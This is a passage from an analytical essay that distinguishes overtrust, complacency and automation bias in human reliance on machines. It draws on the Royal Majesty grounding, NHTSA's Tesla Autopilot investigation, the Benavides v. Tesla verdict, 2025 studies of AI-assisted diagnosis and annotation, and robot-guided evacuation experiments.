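Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and found three elements common to most definitions of complacency: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance visibly suffers. The second element incorporates Moray and Inagaki's point. The third brings back a problem with hindsight, because a nurse who never checks a pump that happens not to fail meets the first two conditions but causes no visible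 harm. It seems better to call her complacent even though no harm resulted.

### The dispute over complacency as a folk label

Dekker and Hollnagel argued more broadly in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. They said that people define such labels by substituting other labels, such as overconfidence, instead of breaking them down into things someone can measure. They also said that nothing could show these labels to be wrong, and that people apply them to new settings without checking that they still fit.

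Accident investigation provides many examples that support this charge. Aerossurance lists meanings that people have given to complacency, including boredom, contentment, overconfidence and a low index of suspicion. A widely used scheme for classifying human error includes complacency among "adverse mental states" without defining it. In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener discussed a definition in which complacency results from experience, training and knowledge, all of which should prevent accidents. An investigator using that definition could call both a novice unaware of the danger and an expert too familiar with it complacent.

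Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found complacency or over-familiarity in 75 per cent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers it examined, going back to 2005. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster on 14 May 2015, a team walked back along the track after lunch while trains were running. They had walked the same way earlier without trouble. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. This isn't complacency in the sense used by Parasuraman and his colleagues, because nobody was monitoring any automation.

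In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label "complacent" with the question of whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and tolerated it. This division closely matches the one in Wagner and colleagues' risk account of overtrust. At Bessacarr, "complacent" would cover both a worker who misjudged the risk, thinking no train would come, and one who recognized the risk but thought the odds were acceptable.

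Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to the folk-model charge by arguing that trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them) can be measured separately from performance and yield falsifiable predictions. Eye-tracking evidence gives their reply some support in the case of complacency. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers whose automated aid failed to warn them of a conflict between two aircraft, and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less. If there had been no difference in looking, complacency would not have explained the misses.

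The reply works for experiments that record monitoring and compare it with a standard. It is much weaker for an accident report whose author infers complacency from the fact that a pilot missed a warning. Dekker and Hollnagel are right that the word explains nothing in such a report, because the missed warning is the only evidence of the complacency that is supposed to explain it.

### A vigilant person can overtrust

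The drug pump also shows that a person can overtrust a machine without being complacent. Ella thinks the pump fails once every 40 hours, but it fails once every ten. By her figures, checking it every 20 minutes is best, so she does. Because she overtrusts the pump, she monitors it too little.

Fay knows the true failure rate but gets absorbed in paperwork and also checks the pump only every 20 minutes. She is complacent but doesn't overtrust the pump. Gina knows the true rate too, but two of her patients are critically ill, so each check carries a penalty of 4 points instead of 1. For her, 20 minutes is the right interval, and she is neither complacent nor overtrusting. An observer timing the checks would record the same behaviour in all three.

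Hana shares Ella's false belief about the pump, but a timer reminds her to look every 10 minutes and she always does. She overtrusts the pump but monitors it perfectly, which puts her in the same position as Beth with the syringes.

Monitoring can also fail to correct a false belief when a person watches the wrong thing. A nurse might check a pump's display every minute without knowing that it shows the dose the pump is programmed to give, which may differ from the dose the patient receives. She is vigilant, but each check only reassures her. The officers of a cruise ship were once in a similar position for more than a day.

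### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the cable to the ship's satellite positioning (GPS) antenna had come loose within an hour of departure, more than 33 hours before the grounding. Lee and See give a shorter period of drift, 24 hours.

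Without a satellite signal, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped briefly and showed small letters on its display. The autopilot treated these estimates as real positions and kept steering by them.

The officers could be called complacent because they did not check the GPS against the ship's working Loran-C receiver, an older radio navigation system that would have shown that the GPS position was wrong. But they did plot the ship's GPS position on a chart every hour. They monitored regularly if monitoring means watching the automated system, but hardly at all if it means comparing the system with an independent source. Applying Moray and Inagaki's test would require knowing how often a good navigator should compare two receivers when one of them has a nearly perfect record.

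This can be called overtrust because the officers seem to have believed the GPS position was accurate when it was miles out. On the capability account, they trusted the receiver too much given the state it was in. It is less clear that they could have known its state, because the evidence was a chirp and a few small letters. This matters under the rule that two situations count as different only if the person could have told them apart, since the designers had arguably made the receiver's two modes nearly indistinguishable.

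Neither complacency nor automation bias covers the last hours before the grounding. The chief officer saw a radar target roughly where he expected a buoy at the entrance to Boston's traffic lanes and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one, marking a wreck. Later, the second officer failed to find the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He explained afterwards that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. He had looked for evidence outside the GPS, and when he didn't find it, he used the GPS position to explain away its absence.

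The Safety Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as a probable cause, along with the company's failure to train them properly and flaws in the design of the system and the procedures for using it. That finding doesn't establish whether the officers trusted the system too much or checked it too little. The second officer's false report to the captain was misconduct regardless of how much he trusted the GPS.

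### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

The second officer's reasoning is a good example of automation bias. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s for a mental shortcut in which people rely on an automated cue instead of gathering and assessing information themselves. It can produce two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's recommendation even though other available information shows that it is wrong.

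In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested students for omission and commission errors on a simulated flight task. Half the students had gauges and an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the gauges. The experimenters told the students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

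When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid in about 65 per cent of cases. The comparison with unaided students is the strength of the design, because it shows that the events were easy to catch and that the aid made people worse at noticing them.

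Students on a simple simulator had little to lose, and a working pilot might have been more careful. The experiment also does not show that the students overtrusted the aid. They had heard that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges could not. Some may have forgotten or doubted this, but others may have found it easier to wait for the aid than to keep reading the gauges. Distinguishing these explanations would have required the students' estimates of the aid's accuracy.

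An error of omission also looks just like the missed failures in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. In both, an automated monitor gives no alert, and a person misses a malfunction because they didn't check a gauge. One group of researchers called this complacency, and the other called it automation bias.

### A model that joins the two through attention

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. In their model, a person's tendency towards complacency depends on the person's attitudes and experience and on how reliable and consistent the system is. When people have several things to do at once, this tendency leads them to shift attention away from the automated task and from information that could confirm or contradict the system.

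As long as the system works, the user faces no penalty and gets more done, so the tendency grows. If the system fails to alert her to a problem, she is likely to make an error of omission. If it gives wrong advice, she is likely to make an error of commission. If she notices the failure, the tendency weakens for a while.

The model treats the nurse's failure to look at the drug pump's display and failure to question a wrong dose as two results of saving attention. It also explains several findings reported by Parasuraman and Manzey. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. If the main cause were a false belief about the system, telling people the truth should be more effective.

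The model fits less well when someone looks at contradicting evidence and follows the system anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which some participants checked all the information they needed to reject a wrong diagnosis but still accepted it. Eye movements would look the same under two different explanations. The participants may have looked at the information without taking it in, which would still be a lapse of attention, or they may have taken it in and decided that the system was more likely to be right, which would be an error in how they weighed the evidence.

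*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, provides further evidence that the two problems differ. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control plant with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave either wrong advice or none. A control group never had an aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did, while missing advice mainly slowed people down.

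Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency. The attribution to complacency is doubtful, because a person whose diagnostic aid goes blank can see that she has to do the work herself. The user of an alarm that fails to sound has no such sign, because the alarm is also silent when all is well. The experiment therefore probably understates how much harm complacency does when a monitoring system fails without showing it.

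### Evidence from AI systems in 2025

Two experiments from 2025 address the same question for AI systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

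The trial shows that bad suggestions can still mislead trained doctors. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. The size of the effect is uncertain for another reason. The comparison group had correct suggestions for all six cases, and the other doctors had them for only three, so part of the gap may come from missing help rather than from harm done by the errors. A third group working without suggestions would have made it possible to separate these effects, as the unaided students did in Skitka and colleagues' experiment.

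In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants review an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, while the others only had to flag it. Those who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions of the system on average, so the extra mistakes came from the effort of correcting. A participant who accepts an error to save herself work shows the behaviour called automation bias without overtrusting the system.

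In the same experiment, however, participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did, and sceptics caught more errors. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptics may also have been more careful in general. Even so, the two results together suggest that a favourable view of a system and the burden of disagreeing with it both make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

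### Extreme bias, or a more active assumption

Wagner and colleagues describe placing one's trust in an "intelligent" technology as, in a sense, a more extreme version of automation bias, which they define as deferring to technology when faced with conflicting information. This fits their best-known example, in which people in a simulated emergency followed a robot even though a standard exit sign pointed another way. However, people can overtrust a system without showing automation bias, so overtrust isn't just a stronger form of it. A visitor in thick smoke with no sign in view may greatly overestimate the guide robot, but she has no conflicting information to disregard.

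The patient who is wrong only about how much a hard floor would hurt is another exception. She overtrusts the lifting robot under Wagner and colleagues' own definition, but she isn't deferring to it, since it gives her no information about the floor. The remark is better read as a comparison that conveys how readily people give way to robots than as a second definition.

Aroyo and colleagues distinguish overtrust from complacency. They treat complacency as a lack of vigilance and give overtrust "a more active meaning", because a person who overtrusts a system actively assumes it can do more than it can. This captures a real difference between Ella, who has a false belief about the pump, and Fay, who has stopped looking at it.

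Overtrust lies in what a person believes, while complacency lies in how often she checks. "Active" is the wrong word for this difference. Parasuraman and Manzey describe complacency under a heavy workload as an active reallocation of attention to other tasks, which may be deliberate. Overtrust can be as passive as any other belief. For example, a hotel guest who has never wondered whether the lift's control system could fail may rely on an assumption she has never put into words.

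Aroyo and colleagues also describe automation bias as thinking that technology is more capable than it really is. This is nearly the same as the capability account of overtrust, and it leaves no term for what Beck and colleagues' participants did when they let errors through because correcting them had become a chore. More usefully, Aroyo and colleagues observe that a person who overtrusts a system either doesn't perceive its errors or perceives them and doesn't lower her trust. Complacency makes her more likely to miss errors, because she seldom checks for them. Automation bias makes her more likely to keep trusting the system after she sees an error, because she can explain it away, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did with the missing buoy.

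A single accident can therefore involve overtrust, complacency and automation bias, but each needs its own evidence and remedy. The table lists all three with the remedies that best fit their causes. These remedies are not equally well supported. Variable reliability, for example, improved monitoring in the 1993 experiment, but making a drug pump less reliable to keep nurses alert would be unacceptable.

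| | What is wrong | How an observer could find it | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | Belief: the person thinks the system more capable, or relying on it less risky, than it is | Ask how often she expects the system to fail and how badly, then compare her answers with test results | Accurate information about failures in the situation she faces, or a system that deserves the trust she already has |
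| Complacency | Monitoring: she checks the system less often than its faults and her other work justify | Record how often she looks, and compare that with the best interval for someone with her workload | Fewer competing tasks, reminders to check, and faults that announce themselves clearly |
| Automation bias | Weighing of evidence: she lets the system's output replace or override other information | Give her a wrong output and reliable evidence against it, and compare her with people who have only the evidence | An independent judgement before she sees the output, and an easy way to reject it |

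## How overtrust differs from ordinary error

A person can follow a robot to a bad outcome without overtrusting it, neglecting to monitor it or disregarding better evidence. She may have chosen well and been unlucky, pressed the wrong button, lost track of what the machine was doing, or not been told a relevant fact. These cases are easy to mistake for overtrust because in each one a person relied on a machine and the result was bad.

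### A good choice that fails one time in six

Suppose a visitor and a guide robot reach a junction where one corridor leads out and the other is a dead end. At such junctions, the robot picks the correct corridor 95 per cent of the time and the visitor does so 80 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so the robot is no more likely to be wrong when the visitor is. The table shows what happens at 1,000 junctions.

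| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor right | 760 | 40 |
| Visitor wrong | 190 | 10 |

They disagree at 230 junctions, and the robot is right at 190 of them, about 83 per cent. Following the robot is therefore the better choice at these junctions, but it still leads her the wrong way about one time in six.

A visitor who always follows the robot takes 50 wrong turns, whereas she would have taken 200 if she had always gone her own way. At 40 of the 50 wrong turns, she had picked the right corridor herself but gave it up for the robot's choice. Someone who investigated only the failures would get a misleading picture, because four out of five incident reports would describe what sounds like overtrust.

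The advice to follow the robot holds even if the robot's mistakes and hers aren't independent. The robot is right at 150 more junctions than she is, so it must be right in 150 more of their disagreements. It is right in 80 to 100 per cent of those disagreements, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

The advice depends on her having no special reason to be sure of herself. Suppose she can see a lit exit sign, and she is right 99 per cent of the time when she can see one. The robot is then right in only about 16 per cent of their disagreements. Following the robot past the sign would be a bad choice even if it happened to lead her out.

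### Judging the decision and judging the result

Peters and Visser judge overtrust by whether the AI system turned out to be wrong, both in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) and in their survey with colleagues. By this standard, the visitor who always follows the robot overtrusts it at the 50 junctions where it is wrong and not at the other 950, although her opinion of it never changes. Nobody could tell whether she was overtrusting it at a given junction until she had turned. Under the capability account, her trust is calibrated at every junction if she thinks the robot is right 95 per cent of the time.

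Peters and Visser are describing what designers should aim for. But until the robot signals to the visitor that its route may be wrong, her failure to spot its mistakes isn't a fault in her trust.

An observer can also miss overtrust when the outcome is good. Suppose the robot is right only 70 per cent of the time, but the visitor thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time. It is now right in about 37 per cent of their disagreements, so she should go her own way. If she follows it instead, she still gets out more than one time in three, but she overtrusts it by 25 points on those occasions too.

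The 70 per cent robot is wrong in 63 per cent of disagreements and the 95 per cent robot in 17 per cent, so a single failure is a good reason to check the robot's record. But to judge the visitor's decision, an investigator needs to know what she knew or could have found out before she turned.

### Slips, lost modes and undisclosed limits

A person makes a slip when she intends one action and carries out another. A nurse who means to reject a syringe from the medicine robot might press "accept" because the two buttons are side by side. She would then be relying on the robot without meaning to, and she may even trust it too little. Moving the buttons apart would help her more than a warning about the robot's scanner.

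Mode confusion is harder to tell from overtrust. Sarter and Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, describe in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) how people lose track of a system's mode and then do something that would be right in a different one. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, plotted positions from their GPS receiver as if they were satellite fixes, after the receiver had switched to dead reckoning.

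The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found similar cases when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, and the driver must supervise both. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, without meaning to or without noticing, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. Autopilot's design made this mistake easier because it resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. The systems NHTSA tested from other makers let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.

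A driver in one of these crashes may have known exactly how well Autosteer holds a lane. Under the capability account, she still trusted the car too much for those few seconds, since she expected it to steer when it couldn't. But telling her that Autosteer was off would have corrected her mistake at once, while figures on how often it fails would have made no difference. Overtrust may have contributed earlier, if it was why she wasn't watching the road.

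The third case is an undisclosed limit. Suppose a cruise control ignores any vehicle moving slower than 20 km/h, and the manufacturer keeps this secret. A driver comes up behind a tractor doing 15 km/h and expects her car to slow down. She may judge the system accurately in all other traffic, and she could not have discovered this limit by being more careful. Trusting the car less would make her brake needlessly behind faster vehicles, whereas one sentence in the manual would solve the problem. She expects too much of the car, but with good reason. If she had never formed any expectation about slow vehicles, she would simply be ignorant of the limit.

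### Can a well-supported belief be overtrust?

Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a person's trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. They test this by asking whether a change in what the system can do would change the person's trust. A visitor who trusts a guide robot because of its friendly voice would trust it just as much if its floor plan were out of date, so her trust is unwarranted even if it matches the robot's record.

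Now suppose a hospital tests its robot on 50 trips through smoke, and a notice in the lobby truthfully reports 48 successes. The robot's real success rate is 90 per cent, and a robot that good would succeed at least 48 times in only about one such test in nine, so the hospital was somewhat lucky. A visitor reads the notice and estimates the robot's chance of success at 96 per cent. Her trust is 6 percentage points too high, but it is warranted by Jacovi and colleagues' criterion, because the notice would probably have reported fewer successes for a worse robot, and she would then have trusted it less.

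Trust can be supported by the evidence a person has and still be unwarranted. Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a letter to NHTSA that misleading safety statistics can encourage drivers to over-rely on Full Self-Driving, another of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. A driver who believes an official-looking crash rate may be reasoning well from what she has read. But her trust is unwarranted if the published figure would look just as good for a worse system.

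The hospital visitor's trust could be called overtrust because she thinks the robot is more reliable than it is, and this can hurt her however carefully she read the notice. The robot fails 10 times in 100, but she thinks it fails 4 times in 100. If waiting for the fire brigade would save her 93 per cent of the time, she will follow the robot even though she would be safer waiting.

The case against calling this overtrust is that she reasoned well, and the word suggests an avoidable mistake. The word also invites the wrong remedy. If the hospital taught visitors to subtract several points from every published figure, visitors would misjudge the robots whose figures are accurate.

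It seems best to call this overtrust but not to blame her for it. The capability and risk accounts compare a person's beliefs with the facts, regardless of how she formed those beliefs, and the hospital needs a term for a dangerous mismatch that more testing could remove. Overtrust in this sense doesn't imply fault. She was not at fault, and her decision was reasonable given what she could have known. The same applies to the driver behind the tractor if she expected her car to brake.

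### What NHTSA concluded about Autopilot

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111, the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer.

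NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) concludes that Autopilot did much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers attentive, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It reports that foreseeable misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other makers generally preferred words like "assist". Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's controls and warnings, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked. In an earlier investigation, NHTSA had not identified a defect trend, but it added that this did not rule out a defect.

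A gap between what drivers expect of the system and what it can do is overtrust in Lee and See's sense. The crash data, however, mostly concern attention. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. Where NHTSA could establish how drivers responded, 82 per cent had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These figures suggest that many drivers weren't watching the road, but they don't show why. Some may have expected the car to brake for them, while others may have been reading a message, as people also do in ordinary cars.

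Crash records also have the same weakness as the incident reports about the guide robot, because they leave out drivers who held the same beliefs but didn't crash. NHTSA's comparison with other makers' systems supports its criticism of Autopilot's design. Its conclusion about what drivers expected would be stronger if the agency had asked a sample of them what they thought the car would do.

### Benavides v. Tesla

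One driver, George McGee, did give evidence about what he expected, saying at the trial, "I trusted the technology too much," according to Michigan Public (2025). On 25 April 2019, he was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

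The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out his beliefs in more detail. He knew the car wasn't self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that watching for them was his job. But he thought it would stop for a parked car. If this is accurate, he overtrusted one function of the car and judged another correctly. However, he testified to this after the crash, when he had reason to shift some of the blame. In the statements at the scene that the order quotes, he said he had dropped his phone, hadn't been looking, and had been using cruise control, but he did not say he had expected the car to stop.

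McGee may have made several other errors at once. Dropping the phone was an accident. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that the phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in cars that don't have Autopilot. He may also have been confused about which mode the car was in. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 miles an hour, and 66 seconds before the crash the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering, so if he missed the alert, he had little else to remind him that anything had changed.

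His decision to look for the phone would have been just as bad if the road had been empty. Autopilot had already locked him out 23 times in three months for inattention. He often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving on.

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road was neither, but the car let the driver use Autosteer there. The parties disputed whether he had read the manual. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom let the claim about inadequate warnings go to trial, partly because drivers might find it hard to learn the risks from a manual on a touchscreen. A manufacturer can therefore disclose a limit and still leave drivers unaware of it.

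On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company (The Express Tribune, 2025). McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share of the award. The Benavides family had sued him separately and settled, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

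The percentages divide responsibility for the harm but do not measure how much of the harm overtrust caused. Jurors could have blamed McGee for speeding, for reaching for his phone or for counting on the car to stop. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that he was the sole cause and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

The same motion cites a test in Florida law under which a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, so high expectations can count against the product. A psychologist may describe drivers who expect a car on "Autopilot" to stop for a parked vehicle as overtrusting it, but if most drivers expect this, a jury may find the car defective.

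Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to McGee (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

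### A short test

An investigator who suspects that overtrust led to an accident can ask five questions.

1. Did the person mean to rely on the system? If she pressed the wrong button, she made a slip.
2. Did she know which mode the system was in? If telling her the mode would have been enough to change what she did, she was confused about the mode.
3. How often did she expect the system to fail in the situation she could see, and how badly? If her answers match the test results, she didn't overtrust it. She was unlucky if relying on it was still her best option, and she overrelied on it if she could see a better one.
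4. If she expected too much, what was her expectation based on? If the manufacturer had hidden the limit, or an honest test had come out too well, she overtrusted the system through no fault of her own.
5. Would an accurate expectation have changed what she did? A driver who would have reached for her phone in any car may well overtrust Autopilot, but that isn't why she crashed.

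## What experiments on robot overtrust show under each definition

An accident investigator has to reconstruct what a person believed about a machine, while an experimenter can ask the person at the time and control how well the machine works. But the experiments researchers usually cite as proof of overtrust mainly recorded whether people followed a robot's instructions.

### The fire evacuation of 2016

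Paul Robinette and four colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

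In the conference room, each participant closed the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, artificial smoke filled the hallway she had come through and set off an alarm. When she opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, now lit red, with its white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway she had come in by.

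All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those people to ignore it. In one of the exploratory studies they then ran with other failures, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that across all the studies, 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left through the marked exit.

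Since all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, the five who didn't must have been among the 16 in the exploratory studies. If the kind of failure had made no difference, all five would have been in the exploratory studies by chance only about once in 200 times. People therefore seem to have reacted when the robot failed badly enough. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

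The main result is also limited evidence about the effect of bad guidance, because it records only whether participants followed the robot. A participant's confidence in the robot could fall from 95 to 60 per cent after a bad tour without changing that choice. The group that saw the bad tour was also small. If one in five such people would refuse to follow, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 18.

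### The three accounts applied to the evacuation

A researcher looking for overtrust in the capability sense would compare each participant's estimate of how likely the robot was to show her a usable exit with the actual likelihood. The reported results include neither figure. The robot's capability is also hard to define because a person was controlling it. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, so participants who expected it to show them a way out were right.

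The best evidence for this kind of overtrust comes from participants' explanations. The researchers later reported that most participants said they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could program it to lead people astray. The first belief was false because the robot knew nothing about the fire. But participants gave these reasons after they had acted, and some may have been making sense of a choice they had hardly thought about.

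Trusting the robot after a bad tour may also have been reasonable. It had taken a roundabout route to a conference room, but now it was standing still and pointing to an exit. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity could think that the robot steers badly but still trust it to point to the right exit.

The risk account requires participants' estimates of the danger, which the reported results also lack. The smoke was artificial, so the real danger was negligible and nobody could have underestimated it by much. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that following the robot might have endangered participants "had this been a real emergency". A participant who suspected a drill and followed out of curiosity judged the risk correctly. A participant overtrusted the robot in Wagner's 2018 sense only if she believed the fire was real and underestimated either the chance that the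 robot would mislead her or the harm that would follow.

Under the reliance account, the participant overtrusted the robot if she had a better option than following it. The only exit she knew was the front door, and the smoke was in the hallway that led to it. Suppose the robot points to a usable exit 80 per cent of the time. She should go back the way she came if there is a 10 per cent chance that the fire blocks that route, but follow the robot if the chance is 30 per cent. The experiment doesn't establish which chance a sensible person would have assumed.

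The dark room is a much clearer case. Furniture blocked the way in, no exit was visible, and the participant knew of a marked door elsewhere. Anyone who believed the fire was real and headed for that room relied on the robot when she shouldn't have. This is the strongest evidence of overtrust in the study, but it comes from a few people in an exploratory condition. The people who waited beside the robot are harder to classify because they may have been undecided.

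In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner said that people tend to overtrust robots, "relying on them when they should not". This is the reliance account, and the dark room case fits it better than it fits the risk-based definition he published in 2018.

### Other reasons to follow the robot

Participants may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told participants that the study was testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. Participants therefore knew they were in a university study, and could assume that the university would not let its robot lead them into a fire. The remark that nobody would program a robot to mislead people is consistent with this explanation, but also with trust in the robot, since Lee and See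 include the designers' intentions among the bases of trust in a machine. Participants may also have trusted the building, since a large university building usually has several exits and a robot pointing down a corridor is probably pointing towards one of them.

The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, note that several participants mentioned the sign on the robot, which lit up during the evacuation. People who obey someone in uniform often have no opinion about that person's competence, and a participant could have obeyed the sign in the same way. Time pressure could also have left her no time to compare the two exits. In either case, she may have complied without holding too favourable a belief about the robot.

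She may also have guessed that the fire was staged and followed the robot because this seemed to be the next task. The same group's *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes the need for a realistic emergency as an important and challenging part of such research. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review, describes a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment.

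None of the reported conditions replaced the robot with another guide, such as a lit arrow on a stand or a stranger in a yellow vest. That comparison could have tested some of these explanations. If just as many people had followed the other guide, the result would have little to do with robots.

### The virtual mazes

Georgia Tech contrasts the evacuation with earlier simulations, in which people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two such experiments, with more mixed results than that account suggests.

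Participants recruited online decided whether to use a guide robot, went through a virtual office building laid out like a maze, and then decided again for a second maze. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered around before finding it, or stopped in the wrong corner. It behaved the same way in both mazes, but participants didn't know this.

In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus for getting out within 30 seconds, after which the bonus shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. In the other, 129 people were told to act as if the emergency were real and that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table shows what people who had used the robot in the first maze did and reported in the second maze.

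| | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, good robot | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, bad robot | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, good robot | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, bad robot | about 50% | about 35% |

In the bonus experiment, 42 people used a bad robot again, and 20 of them didn't say they trusted it. A researcher who had recorded only their choices would have counted all 42 as trusting the robot. Their comments show that 15 were curious, while 12 either hadn't noticed that the robot had done badly or expected it to do better next time.

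These experiments come closer than the fire evacuation to a fair test of misplaced reliance, because participants had some idea of their alternatives. The bonus group was told that people typically earned about $1 with a robot that found the exit quickly, nothing with one that didn't, and 50 cents without a robot. Using the robot would therefore earn more on average only if it was more than 50 per cent likely to find the exit quickly. A participant who expected a bad robot to improve overrated its capability and relied on it wrongly, but one who expected it to fail again and gave up 50 cents to watch didn't overtrust it.

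In the simulated emergency, people's choices matched their reported trust more closely. Robinette and colleagues conclude that people may keep using a robot they don't trust when little is at stake, but are more likely to act on their distrust when the risk is higher. Even so, about half of the people a robot had failed used it again.

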